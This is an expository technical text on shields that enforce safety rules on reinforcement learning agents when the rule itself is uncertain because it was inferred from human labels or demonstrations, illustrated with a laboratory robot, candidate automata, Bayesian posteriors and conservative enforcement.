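# Enforcing a safety rule that is uncertain because it was inferred from human feedback

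## Safety automata, shields and a rule learned from feedback

Runtime enforcement means watching a system while it acts and stepping in before it breaks a rule. When the system is a learning agent, researchers call the enforcer a *shield*. It sits between the agent and its environment and blocks or replaces actions after which nothing could reliably prevent a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

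A shield of this kind comes with a proof that the agent will keep the rule. The proof requires a model of how the environment can respond to the agent and an exact statement of the rule. Engineers normally write that statement themselves. But many rules that people want a machine to keep exist only as judgements about cases, as when a supervisor labels one of a robot's runs acceptable and another unacceptable. A program can infer a rule from such labels, but usually several rules fit all the labels and classify other runs differently. The shield has to act before anyone has settled which rule the supervisor meant.

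For a single known rule the problem has a complete solution, and the methods for uncertain rules build on it.

### Traces, safety properties and automata

A run of an agent produces a *trace*, a sequence with one entry per time step. The entry can be an event ("pick up", "enter") or a list of the statements that are true at that step ("carrying", "in the kitchen"). A rule here is a set of permitted traces.

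The usual notation for such sets is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It adds to "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about later steps:

- X *p* ("next"): *p* holds at the next step.
- G *p* ("always"): *p* holds now and at every later step.
- F *p* ("eventually"): *p* holds now or at some later step.
- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that.

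The operators nest. G(pick → X wash), for instance, requires that a wash immediately follow every pick-up.

A rule is a *safety property* if every trace that breaks it has a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning that no continuation could repair. *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes by Bollig (2026), applies this test to the basic formulas. G *p* is a safety property because no continuation can undo a step without *p*. F *p* is not, because however long a robot has gone without washing, it might still wash. *p* U *q* is not one either. It requires *q* to hold at some point, so a trace where *p* holds forever and *q* never does breaks the rule without containing a bad prefix.

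The right operator for a "not until" rule is the *weak until*, written *p* W *q*, which holds if either *p* U *q* or G *p* holds. For example, "Stay out of the kitchen until you have washed" forbids entering before washing but does not require anyone to wash. Unlike *p* U *q*, *p* W *q* does not require *q* ever to hold, so it is a safety property. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference table of formulas for common requirements, uses weak until for the pattern in which one event must not occur after a second event until a third occurs.

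A *safety automaton* is a machine that checks such a rule step by step. It has a finite set of states, including one start state, and exactly one transition for each combination of state and possible trace entry. Each state is either safe or bad. In the version used in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), no transition leads from a bad state to a safe one, so a violation is permanent. A trace keeps the rule exactly when the automaton never enters a bad state while reading it. Known algorithms translate any LTL safety formula into a safety automaton. Automata can also express some safety rules that LTL cannot, as Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *RECREG*. *RECREG* uses the same machine with the labels swapped, so that it "accepts" the bad prefixes.

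### Building the shield

The construction starts from a finite model of the environment, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the states that each action might lead to. It treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. This assumption is pessimistic, but it requires no probabilities, which people often lack the data to estimate.

The first step is to form the *product* of the environment and the automaton. Each product state is a pair (*s*, *q*) of an environment state *s* and an automaton state *q*. When the environment moves to *s′*, the automaton reads the trace entry for that move and goes to *q′*, so the new product state is (*s′*, *q′*). The pair is needed because a rule can depend on history. Suppose two robots stand at the same kitchen door with empty hands, but one handled a chemical an hour ago. They have the same environment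 state but different automaton states. Once the relevant history is part of the state, a rule about the past becomes a rule about which states to avoid. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses the same technique for limits on a vehicle's speed and acceleration, which depend on its last few positions.

Next, mark as bad every product state whose automaton part is bad. Avoiding these is not enough by itself. A car that is one metre from a cliff and moving fast has broken no rule yet, and it is too late to do anything about it. So the third step works backwards. Let Win₀ be the set of all product states that are not bad. Then repeat:

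Win*ᵢ*₊₁ = the states in Win*ᵢ* that have at least one action all of whose possible outcomes lie in Win*ᵢ*.

Each round either removes a state or changes nothing, and there are finitely many states, so the process must stop. Game theorists call the final set, written Win here, the *winning region*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls the removed states dangerous and notes that the computation takes time linear in the size of the product.

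The last step constructs the shield, which in each state of Win allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in Win. Designers can install it as a pre-shield, which gives the agent the list of allowed actions to choose from, or as a post-shield, which lets the agent choose freely and replaces its choice only if it is not on the list.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate what the backward step adds with the example of a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second may flow out at any time. The tank must neither fill up completely nor run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Working back from the bad level of 100 litres, the first round removes the states with 98 litres or more in which the valve must stay open for one more second, since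 another 2 litres may arrive. The second removes those with 96 or more and two compulsory seconds left. At 94 litres with the valve closed, opening it could lead to 96 litres with two compulsory seconds left, which is a removed state, but leaving it closed is safe. The state therefore stays in the set and loses only the action "open". The finished shield prevents the valve from opening whenever the level is above 93, several seconds before any overflow. A similar calculation at the bottom of the tank makes the shield keep the valve open until the level reaches 4. The product in this example has 602 states, most of which remain in the set.

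### Why the shield is safe, and why it blocks no more than it must

The safety argument is short. Suppose the run starts in Win. Every state in Win has at least one allowed action, or the construction would have removed it, so the shield never leaves the agent without a move. Every allowed action leads back into Win whatever the environment does. The run therefore stays in Win forever, Win contains no bad state, and the trace keeps the rule. (If the start state is not in Win, no shield exists, and the designer has to relax the rule or change the environment.)

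The second property is *maximal permissiveness*, which means that this enforcer allows every run that some safe enforcer would allow. Every state outside Win is either bad or was removed in some round of the construction because each action there had a possible outcome that was bad or already removed. From a removed state, a hostile environment can therefore bring the run at least one round closer to the bad states at every step, whatever the agent does, until it reaches one. An enforcer that allows an action with a possible outcome outside Win cannot guarantee safety, so no safe enforcer can allow more than this one.

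Safety properties are special in having such a best enforcer. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) compares enforcers by the sets of behaviours they allow. It proves that "stay in the winning set" is the most permissive strategy in every game of this kind and, conversely, that any game with a most permissive winning strategy is in effect a safety game. The rule "wash eventually", for example, has no most permissive enforcer. An enforcer could let the robot put off washing ten times before making it wash, but one that allowed eleven postponements would be more permissive, and the number can always be raised. An enforcer that allowed every postponement would also allow the robot never to wash, which breaks the rule.

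Tolerating some risk instead of requiring certainty has a similar drawback, because there is no longer a unique best shield. A drone cannot rule out that another aircraft will fly into it, so its designers may accept any action whose probability of ending in a violation, given the safest possible behaviour afterwards, stays within a limit. The product can still be used to calculate this risk, since Goodall and Belardinelli show that the probability of keeping the rule equals one minus the probability of ever reaching a bad product state. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an agent has four steps, one of its two actions carries a 10% chance of disaster each time, and the designer tolerates 10% overall. A shield that looks at each state in isolation allows the risky action every time, since taking it once and being careful afterwards is within the limit. An agent that takes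 it all four times meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. A shield that tracks the risk already taken would allow it once. Goodall and Belardinelli use a stricter remedy and give each step its own small risk limit, with the limits adding up to no more than the total.

All of this depends on the model of the environment. If the model assumes a maximum inflow below 3 litres a second but the real inflow can reach that rate, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid. Alshiekh and colleagues make this explicit by counting any run in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the agent, since the shield's guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. Maximal permissiveness also depends on the model. A coarse model includes outcomes that never happen in reality, and the shield blocks actions because of them.

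Much of the research since 2017 has addressed this first premise. Waga and colleagues learn an approximate model from the agent's own experience during training, and let the shield permit untried actions so that the agent can explore. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shields against a whole set of dynamics that fit the data, because the statistical errors in a single best estimate undermine the guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that computes a shield from inside the standard Python toolkit for training agents, though the user still has to supply the model and the rule.

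The second premise has the same weakness as the first. A shield built from the wrong rule enforces that rule perfectly, and maximal permissiveness makes this worse because the shield allows everything the rule permits.

### A laboratory robot and three rules

Suppose a robot works in a laboratory next to a kitchen. Its trace consists of four kinds of event: picking up a chemical, putting it down, washing, and entering the kitchen. The robot can also wait, which changes nothing. It can pick up a chemical only when its hands are empty, and put down only what it is carrying. After each visit to the kitchen it returns to the laboratory, so it can enter again later. Assume that this model of the environment is exactly right, so only the rule is in doubt.

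A human supervisor has looked at two runs. In the first, the robot picked up a chemical and entered the kitchen while carrying it, without having washed. The supervisor labelled this unsafe. In the second, the robot entered without having touched anything, and the supervisor labelled this safe. The first label excludes the possibility that anything goes. The second excludes a blanket ban on the kitchen. Three rules that fit both are:

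- **H1**: never enter after any pick-up. In LTL: G(pick → G ¬enter).
- **H2**: never enter after a pick-up until washing. In LTL: G(pick → (¬enter W wash)).
- **H3**: never enter while carrying. In LTL: G(pick → (¬enter W put down)).

A supervisor could reasonably have had any of these rules in mind. H1 would suit a substance that washing cannot remove, H2 one that leaves residue on the gripper, and H3 one that is dangerous only in bulk. Other rules also fit the two labels, such as one that forbids entry only when the robot is both carrying and unwashed, but the example omits them to stay small.

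Each of the three automata has a start state, *clear*; a state *armed*; and a bad state, *broken*, which it cannot leave. Picking up the chemical moves the automaton from clear to armed. Entering is harmless in clear but moves the automaton from armed to broken. The automata differ only in what returns them from armed to clear: nothing in H1, washing in H2, and putting the chemical down in H3. All other events leave the state unchanged.

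The environment's only relevant feature is whether the robot's hands are full, so its product with H2's automaton has six pairs, two of them bad. The other four are (empty, clear), (carrying, armed), (empty, armed) and (carrying, clear); the robot reaches the last by washing while it still holds the chemical. The backward step removes none of these four, because the robot can wait in any of them and remain there. The shield for H2 therefore allows everything except "enter" in the two armed pairs. The shields for H1 and H3 likewise each block entry while their own automaton is armed. Waiting is safe under all three rules, so it is a *fallback*, an action the enforcer can always substitute when it is unsure.

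The rules disagree only about entries that follow a pick-up. Those come in four kinds, where "washed" means that the robot has washed since it last picked something up:

| State of the robot on entering | Example trace | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying, unwashed | pick up, enter | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Empty-handed, unwashed | pick up, put down, enter | forbids | forbids | permits |
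| Carrying, washed | pick up, wash, enter | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Empty-handed, washed | pick up, put down, wash, enter | forbids | permits | permits |

H1 forbids everything that H2 or H3 forbids. H2 and H3 each permit an entry that the other forbids, so neither is more cautious than the other.

The agreement in the first row is about entering, and it may not extend to what the robot does beforehand. Suppose the only way to the kitchen is a moving walkway that gives the robot time for one event before delivering it inside. Beside the walkway there is a shelf but no sink. A robot that is carrying and unwashed tries to step on. Under H3, the shield allows this, then requires the robot to use the shelf. Under H2, the backward step removes the walkway state because the robot could not wash in time, so the shield blocks the first step onto it. H1's shield does the same. The backward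 step therefore creates a disagreement one move earlier than the table suggests. The building without the walkway is enough for comparing methods of enforcement.

Suppose that before any feedback, H1, H2 and H3 had probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, perhaps because washing rules are common in laboratories and absolute bans are rare. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these *prior* probabilities by the probability of the observed labels under the corresponding hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The observed labels have the same probability, *c*, under all three hypotheses, so the *posterior* probability of H1, its probability after feedback, is 0.2*c* / (0.2*c* + 0.5*c* + 0.3*c*) = 0.2. H2 and H3 likewise stay at 0.5 and 0.3. This calculation assumes that the supervisor is equally reliable whichever rule is true, and that the choice of runs to show the supervisor did not depend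 on which rule is true. Under those assumptions, a thousand more labels on runs like these two would not change the probabilities.

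## What several fitting automata leave undecided

Three rules fit the supervisor's two labels, and applying Bayes' rule left their probabilities unchanged at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An enforcer can use the list of rules alone or the list with the probabilities. The two come from different learning methods, which react quite differently when some of the feedback is wrong.

### A set of candidates or a distribution over them

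A *candidate* is a safety automaton, or the formula it comes from, that fits the feedback so far. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a rule fits labelled runs exactly when it accepts every run labelled good and rejects every run labelled bad. The *candidate set*, which learning theorists call the version space, contains every rule under consideration that passes this test. H1, H2 and H3 are in the set, and "anything goes" is not. Because membership is all or nothing, no member ranks above another.

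A posterior adds the ranking. For a rule φ and feedback D, Bayes' rule gives

P(φ | D) = P(D | φ) P(φ) / Σ P(D | ψ) P(ψ),

where the sum runs over all the rules ψ in play. P(φ) is the prior, and P(D | φ) is the *likelihood*, the probability of this feedback if φ were the true rule. If labels are never wrong, an inconsistent rule has likelihood zero, and the rules with a positive posterior are exactly the candidate set. Once the learner allows for errors, no rule's probability ever reaches zero, and somebody has to decide how small a probability to ignore.

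In practice, neither form covers every rule that fits, because there are infinitely many. For example, a version of H2 that reverses its verdict from the thousandth entry onwards also fits the supervisor's two labels. Software therefore has to limit its search, usually by automaton size. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues list the 20 smallest consistent automata and draw one at random, favouring the smaller ones.

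Size here is the number of bits needed to write the automaton down, most of which encode its transitions between states, so it depends on the notation. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) runs the same search but writes each rule as a combination of several smaller automata, which makes the search favour rules that split up neatly. For the laboratory robot, a prior based on size would rank H1 first, because H1 never returns from armed to clear and so needs the smallest automaton of the three. The prior based on what is common in laboratories ranked H1 last, and the labels give no basis for choosing between the two priors.

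### Where the likelihood comes from

For labels, the likelihood depends on how reliable the supervisor is. It is harder to calculate for demonstrations, because the learner needs the probability that a person with this rule in mind would have acted this way.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, restrict the search to formulas that combine three kinds of clause: a condition always holds, a subtask eventually gets done, or one subtask comes before another. Their prior is a small random program that includes each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8, then draws an ordering of the subtasks. They tried three ways of drawing the ordering: one fixed sequence, several independent sequences, and a forest, in which a subtask must precede everything below it in its tree.

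They also compare two stand-ins for the likelihood. The simpler one gives a demonstration probability 1 − ε if it satisfies the formula and ε otherwise. The other also favours stricter formulas. The clauses of a formula with *N* clauses can be true or false in 2*ᴺ* combinations, only one of which satisfies the formula. A demonstration is therefore unlikely to satisfy a long formula by accident, and one that satisfies two formulas favours the longer by a factor of 2 for each extra clause.

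The choice of likelihood can matter more than the data. Suppose the laboratory supervisor demonstrates instead of labelling, and in three separate runs steers the robot into the kitchen before it has touched anything. This is one of five kinds of entry; the other four follow a pick-up. H1 permits only this kind, while H2 and H3 each permit three kinds, including this one. If a demonstrator picks at random among the permitted kinds, each of these entries has probability 1 under H1 and 1/3 under the other two rules. After three of them, the probability of H1 has risen from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/27), or about 0.87. Under the simpler likelihood it would still be 0.2. Favouring H1 is reasonable if the supervisor would have shown other kinds of entry had they been allowed. It is much less reasonable if the supervisor had another reason not to show them, such as a sink that was out of order that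 morning.

There are too many formulas to score one by one, so Shah and colleagues draw 10,000 samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits formulas in proportion to their posterior probability. In a simulated navigation task with four sites to visit in a fixed order, the likelihood that rewards strictness was better at recovering the complete rule. The simpler likelihood concentrated the posterior on short formulas that every demonstration satisfied but that ruled out very little.

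Shah and colleagues also tested their method on setting a real dinner table, using 71 demonstrations from six people. They report more than 90% similarity between the inferred and true rules, where similarity is the number of clauses that two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. However, with the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula included an unintended clause requiring the fork to be placed before the spoon. Only four demonstrations had violated it. With the prior of independent sequences, the true formula was always among the top five. The researchers regard an extra ordering as harmless because a robot that obeys it still sets the table correctly. It matters more in a shield, which would stop a robot from placing the items in another acceptable order.

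A similar thing happened with labelled data. A mission commander had marked whether the pilots met each of three objectives in 24 simulated air-combat exercises. The inferred formulas predicted these marks better than recurrent neural networks did, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with 1 the best) of 0.67 to 0.88 against 0.48 to 0.53. But the formula for losing no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which has no bearing on that objective but tended to happen in the missions that met it.

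### Modelling the demonstrator

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces the stand-in likelihood with an explicit model of the demonstrator. In this model, the demonstrator knows the rule, tries to satisfy it and sometimes fails, and the learner knows how the environment responds to each action. Many ways of acting have the same success rate, and the principle of maximum causal entropy selects the most random of those in which no action depends on future chance events.

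The calculation runs backwards from the end of a demonstration. A finished run has value θ if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The value *Q* of an action is the average value of the situations it can lead to. The value of a situation is *V* = ln Σ exp(*Q*), summed over the available actions. The modelled demonstrator takes an action with probability exp(*Q* − *V*). A larger θ makes the model succeed more often, so the program adjusts θ until the model succeeds as often as the real demonstrator. The likelihood is then the product of the probabilities of the observed actions and their outcomes.

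Because the model expects some failures, a failed attempt can still be evidence for the rule. In an experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, an agent moves around a grid and slips one time in 32. It has to reach a recharging tile within ten steps, avoid lava and, if it steps in water, dry off before recharging. The learner saw six unlabelled demonstrations, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping and could not dry off in time. Of the eight rules compared, the true one had the highest log-likelihood, 27 above that of "anything goes". The runner-up, which was the same rule without the ban on lava, scored 15 on this measure, so the demonstrations are e¹², or about 160,000, times as likely under the true rule.

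The researchers chose the eight rules themselves and left open how to search for others and how to set the priors. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* addresses both problems. It makes the posterior proportional to exp(−(size + θ × surprise)), where θ is now just a weight and a rule's surprise is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under it. The search starts with a guessed rule and looks for a path whose relabelling would make the demonstrations less surprising. It then adds that path as a conjectured example, finds small automata that fit all the examples so far, and repeats. On a similar grid, given the rest of the task and one unfinished demonstration, it took fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton that required drying off between water and recharging.

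Candidate formulas can also be ranked without probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, score each formula on its complexity and on how well it explains the behaviour. They base the explanation score on a *violation cost*, the smallest number of time steps that one would have to delete from a run to make it satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A formula that permits everything has zero cost on every demonstration, so they subtract the cost that random behaviour would incur, and a formula that random behaviour also satisfies gains nothing. An enforcer could take the best-scoring formulas as its candidates, but it would have no probabilities to weigh them by.

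### Wrong labels and damaged traces

Suppose the laboratory supervisor now labels two more runs as safe: "pick up, put down, enter" and "pick up, wash, enter". Of the three rules, only H3 permits the first run and only H2 permits the second. A learner that treats every label as correct therefore discards H1 and H2 after the first label and H3 after the second, which leaves no candidate rule for a shield to enforce.

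With a posterior that allows for a 5% error rate, the put-down label moves the probabilities from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.89. The washing label then moves them to 0.01, 0.62 and 0.37. This avoids ruling out every candidate, but it may also be wrong. Both labels are correct if the true rule forbids entry only when the robot is both carrying and unwashed, and that rule was not among the candidates. An empty set would at least have made the problem obvious. The posterior still adds up to one, so a person would have to check how improbable the labels were under every candidate to notice the problem.

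A candidate set can also include formulas that misclassify some examples. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas, describes a loss function equal to the share of examples a formula misclassifies. A solver can search for a small formula that minimises this loss, treating the formula's grammar as a hard constraint and agreement with each label as an optional one. Over the supervisor's four labels, H1 has a loss of 50% and H2 and H3 each have a loss of 25%, so a tolerance of 25% would keep H2 and H3.

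Sometimes the recording is wrong even though the label is right. If H2 is the true rule and the robot picks up a chemical, puts it down, washes and enters, the supervisor correctly labels the run safe. But if the sensor misses the wash, the log has a blank step in its place. The log then shows the robot entering safely without washing, so the learner discards H2.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses this problem by grouping each recorded trace with every trace that differs from it in at most *k* entries, where an entry is the truth value of one statement at one step. The learner looks for the smallest formula that gives the right verdict on at least one trace in each group, apart from a tolerated share of groups. With *k* = 1, the laboratory log's group includes the trace with the wash restored, so H2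 survives. But it also includes a trace without the recorded entry to the kitchen, which H1 permits, so H1 survives too. Allowing for damaged traces makes labels less informative, and here the label eliminates none of the three candidates.

The results are modest, and Fahim and colleagues call them preliminary. In one test the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three cases out of four, their method learned from damaged traces that the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied, which reverses the dependence and omits the temperature. On six common formula patterns the method mostly recovered part of the temporal structure, but for two of them it returned a formula with no temporal operator. One of the two was the simple safety rule G ¬*x*, "never *x*". The method returned ¬*x*, which forbids *x* only at the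 first step, so a shield built on it would give no protection after that. The method did not recover the true formula exactly in any of the ten tests, although it generally came closer than methods that assume clean traces.

Feedback can also be clean but too scarce to determine the full rule. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), the task was to reach *a* and then *b*. From a sample of 10, the algorithm inferred only that *b* happens with high probability. With larger samples, the inferred formula included *a* but still not the order.

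### Doubt about the rule, the world and the current state

A robot can also know its rule but not know whether it is complying. Suppose the robot is certain of H2 but its wash sensor is unreliable. After a possible wash, H2's automaton may be armed or clear, so the enforcer has to track both possibilities. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) is part of the research on this uncertainty about events and states. The robot may also be uncertain about how its environment behaves, such as whether the floor is slippery or how fast the walkway moves. Some methods handle this by shielding against a whole set of possible dynamics.

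These kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. A better sensor or another wash settles whether the robot has washed, and experience of the floor shows how slippery it is. Only information about what the supervisor wants can help decide between H2 and H3, because the world behaves identically under both. An enforcer that merged all this uncertainty into one number, such as a 70% chance that entering is a violation, would have no basis for choosing between inspecting the gripper and finding the supervisor.

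*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) puts probabilities on the transitions of a single automaton, so some of the traces it accepts are more probable than others. The robot uses these probabilities as preferences among acceptable ways of doing a task. They do not measure how likely the automaton is to be the right one.

### One monitor for all the candidates

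The monitor can easily track several rules at once by storing the current state of each candidate's automaton and passing every event to all of them. For the laboratory robot, the combined state is written as three letters, one each for H1, H2 and H3, where C means clear and A means armed. The combined state starts as CCC.

Leaving aside broken states, each of the three automata is either clear or armed. That makes eight combinations, but the robot can reach only five. From CCC, a pick-up arms all three automata and leads to AAA. From there, washing clears H2 and leads to ACA, and putting the chemical down clears H3 and leads to AAC. Doing both, in either order, leads to ACC. Another pick-up, from AAC or ACC, leads back to AAA. The other three combinations, CAA, CAC and CCA, require H1 to be clear while another automaton is armed. That cannot happen, because only a pick-up arms any automaton,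 every pick-up arms H1, and nothing clears H1.

| Combined state | After "pick up" | After "put down" | After "wash" | Rules that permit entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | AAA | not possible | CCC | H1, H2, H3 |
| AAA | not possible | AAC | ACA | none |
| AAC | AAA | not possible | ACC | H3 |
| ACA | not possible | ACC | ACA | H2 |
| ACC | AAA | not possible | ACC | H2, H3 |

Including the environment in this product adds no states, because H3 is armed exactly when the robot's hands are full. If the robot enters from ACC, H1 moves to broken and stays there, while the monitor keeps tracking H2 and H3.

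Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, use the same construction for a robot that has a probability distribution over LTL formulas and plans to satisfy it in one of several senses. In their small example, both formulas require the robot to avoid a threat and eventually reach a site, and one also requires it to visit another site first. The automata have four and three states, which makes twelve pairs, but only five are reachable from the start. Such reductions are common when candidates resemble each other, as rules that fit the same feedback often do, but they aren't guaranteed. In the worst case, twenty unrelated automata with three states each have 3²⁰ reachable combinations, about 3.5 billion. A monitor would still only have to store twenty current states, but the backward computation that builds a shield may have to visit all the combinations.

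The probabilities are kept separately from the combined state. Any event can change the combined state, but the posterior changes only when new feedback arrives, because the robot's own actions are not evidence about what the supervisor meant. If the robot enters the kitchen a hundred times from AAC and no one comments, the probability of H3 stays the same.

### Rules that differ only on a new task

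The rules give different answers in three of the table's states: AAC, ACA and ACC. Each is a *disagreement*, a reachable situation in which some candidates permit an action and others forbid it. Because the situation must be reachable, disagreement depends on the task as well as on the rules.

In a laboratory with no sink and no shelf, the robot can neither wash nor put anything down, so it keeps any chemical it picks up. The only reachable states are CCC and AAA. The three rules agree in both, so a shield for any one of them would be enough, whichever is true. If the laboratory has a shelf but no sink, the robot can also reach AAC, where H3 differs from H1 and H2, which remain indistinguishable. If it has a sink but no shelf, the robot can reach ACA instead, where H2 differs from the other two. All three rules can be told apart only in a laboratory with both a sink and a shelf.

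More generally, candidates agree relative to a task if their shields allow the same actions in every reachable state of the product. The test must compare shields, not just immediate violations, because two rules can match on entering and still differ on an earlier step, as in the moving walkway example.

Suppose that all the feedback comes from the laboratory without a sink or shelf, and that the robot then moves to one that has both. In the old laboratory, every possible run had the same verdict under H1, H2 and H3, so every label had the same likelihood under all three. Ten thousand labels would have left the posterior equal to the prior, even if the learner had predicted every one correctly. In the new laboratory, the robot puts its chemical on the shelf, walks to the kitchen door, and is in AAC. The probability of 0.3 that it may enter comes entirely from the prior.

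Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned automata for the water-and-recharging task that differed from the true one in how they treated some continuations of a run. On that grid, with its limited planning horizon, the differences hardly affected behaviour, and many of the automata had exactly the same score. They describe this as a fundamental limitation of demonstrations, because without a strong prior or other information, nobody can learn that a task forbids lava by watching demonstrations in a workspace that has no lava.

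This complicates one of the main arguments for learning rules in the form of automata or logic. The meaning of a numerical reward can change when a goal moves or the floor gets more slippery, whereas "wash before entering" means the same in any building. Kasenberg and Scheutz likewise count it as an advantage that people can apply a learned formula to new problems. The formula will give a definite verdict on a new problem, but so will every other candidate that fits the feedback. Reuse takes the robot to places where these verdicts differ and the old feedback doesn't show which is right. Changing the task can therefore increase the uncertainty that matters, even though the candidate set and the posterior stay the same. It can also reduce that uncertainty, since a robot that moves from a well-equipped laboratory to a bare one can ignore the differences between H1, H2 and H3.

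### A mined rule in new surroundings

Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, tested how well a learned rule transfers in practice. They learned constraints from recordings of one kind of behaviour and used them, without retraining anything, to shield driving and navigation programs that were not involved in the learning. Researchers call this *zero-shot* use.

The constraints are formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as speed and distance. The recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers made bad examples by distorting the good ones, for instance by speeding them up or moving the robot closer to people. An evolutionary search guided by a language model then looked for a formula that the originals satisfy and the distorted copies break, with a penalty for complexity. From driving logs, it recovered rules such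 as stopping at red lights and keeping a distance from other vehicles. From recordings of people steering robots along pavements, it produced 17 clauses that must always hold, including one that requires the robot to stay at least 0.48 metres from the nearest obstacle.

The shield predicts the next five steps for each available action. If the program's choice would break the formula and a person or vehicle is close, the shield replaces that choice with the action that has the best predicted safety margin. In some settings, it also gives some weight to the program's preference. The shield does not compute backward over all future states, so there is no proof that a safe action will always remain.

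On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, the shield still reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and red-light violations from 13 to 3, while the overall driving score rose from 63.0 to 65.6. In HA-VLN-CE, a simulated robot walks among people indoors. Over 1,839 episodes run with and without the shield, the share that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one navigation program and from 30.1% to 5.2% for a simpler one. Success rates moved by about one percentage point, which is within statistical noise.

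In each test, Nukapotula and colleagues enforced a single formula, with no set of alternatives and no posterior, and compared the shield with having no shield. The experiments therefore do not measure what a second formula would have added. But their check on the artificial bad examples does provide some alternatives. They fitted the pavement constraint in two other ways, once with an earlier method called TeLEx, which uses only good examples, and once with their own search but without the bad examples. On the original recordings and distorted copies, all three formulas had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on good and on bad examples) between 0.82 and 0.85. They also performed similarly on real simulator data from HA-VLN-CE, where each flagged about half of the contacts with people. They differed on the kind of distortion that each formula detected least often. The chosen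 formula caught 46% of those cases, TeLEx's caught 3%, and the one from the search without bad examples caught none.

Three constraints can therefore seem interchangeable on average but differ on one kind of behaviour. The kinds of behaviour the chosen formula covers depend on which distortions somebody thought of. When the researchers withheld every distortion that involved keeping the wrong distance for the crowd's density, the new formula retained only 4% of the detection that those examples had contributed. It retained 10% for speed and other aspects of the robot's own motion. For clearance and social distance it retained more than half, because the good recordings already contained most of the necessary information about them.

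## Conservative enforcement: satisfying every candidate at once

If the supervisor's rule is H1, H2 or H3 but no one yet knows which, the robot can still act safely as long as its shield allows only behaviour that all three accept. This approach, called *conservative enforcement*, needs no probabilities, and its guarantee is almost as strong as the one for a single known rule.

### The guarantee

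Each candidate accepts a set of traces, and conservative enforcement uses the intersection of these sets as its rule. The intersection is itself a safety property, because any trace outside it violates some candidate, and a bad prefix for that candidate is also a bad prefix for the intersection. Its automaton is a combined monitor that tracks every candidate's state, and a combined state is bad if any candidate has been violated. The backward computation then runs on the product of this monitor and the environment, as it does for a single rule.

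The proof of safety takes three lines:

1. If the environment model is right and the run starts in the winning region, the shield keeps the run inside the intersection.
2. Every candidate accepts every trace in the intersection.
3. If the true rule is a candidate, it therefore accepts the run.

The argument also works for infinitely many candidates. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) infers the position of obstacles from the routes of a demonstrator who avoided them. It calls a position guaranteed safe if no obstacle that could explain the demonstrations covers it. To check this without listing every possible obstacle, the program uses a solver to search for one that covers the position and fits the demonstrations. If the solver proves that there is none, the position is guaranteed safe. A program that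 learns automata could test a trace in the same way, by searching for a consistent automaton that rejects it.

No shield can give this guarantee and allow more actions. Outside the winning region, a hostile environment can force the run to violate at least one candidate rule, and that candidate could be the true rule given the feedback.

How much the shield allows depends on which candidates are in the set. Adding one can only shrink the region that all of them accept, and a far-fetched one can shrink it to nothing. Chou and colleagues give an example in which the learner does not know exactly what the demonstrator was trying to minimise. Their method recovers the safe and unsafe regions exactly with a family of cost functions that has 20 parameters but always penalises long paths. It cannot identify any region as safe or unsafe with a two-parameter family that allows negative values, because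 the demonstrator might then have wanted the longest possible path, which would explain the detours without any obstacle.

### When the true rule is missing

The last line of the proof requires the true rule to be in the set, and a learner cannot check this by looking at how well its candidates fit. Suppose the supervisor also worries about food getting into the chemicals, and has this rule in mind:

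- **H4**: never enter after a pick-up until washing, and never pick up after a visit to the kitchen until washing. In LTL: G(pick → (¬enter W wash)) ∧ G(enter → (¬pick W wash)).

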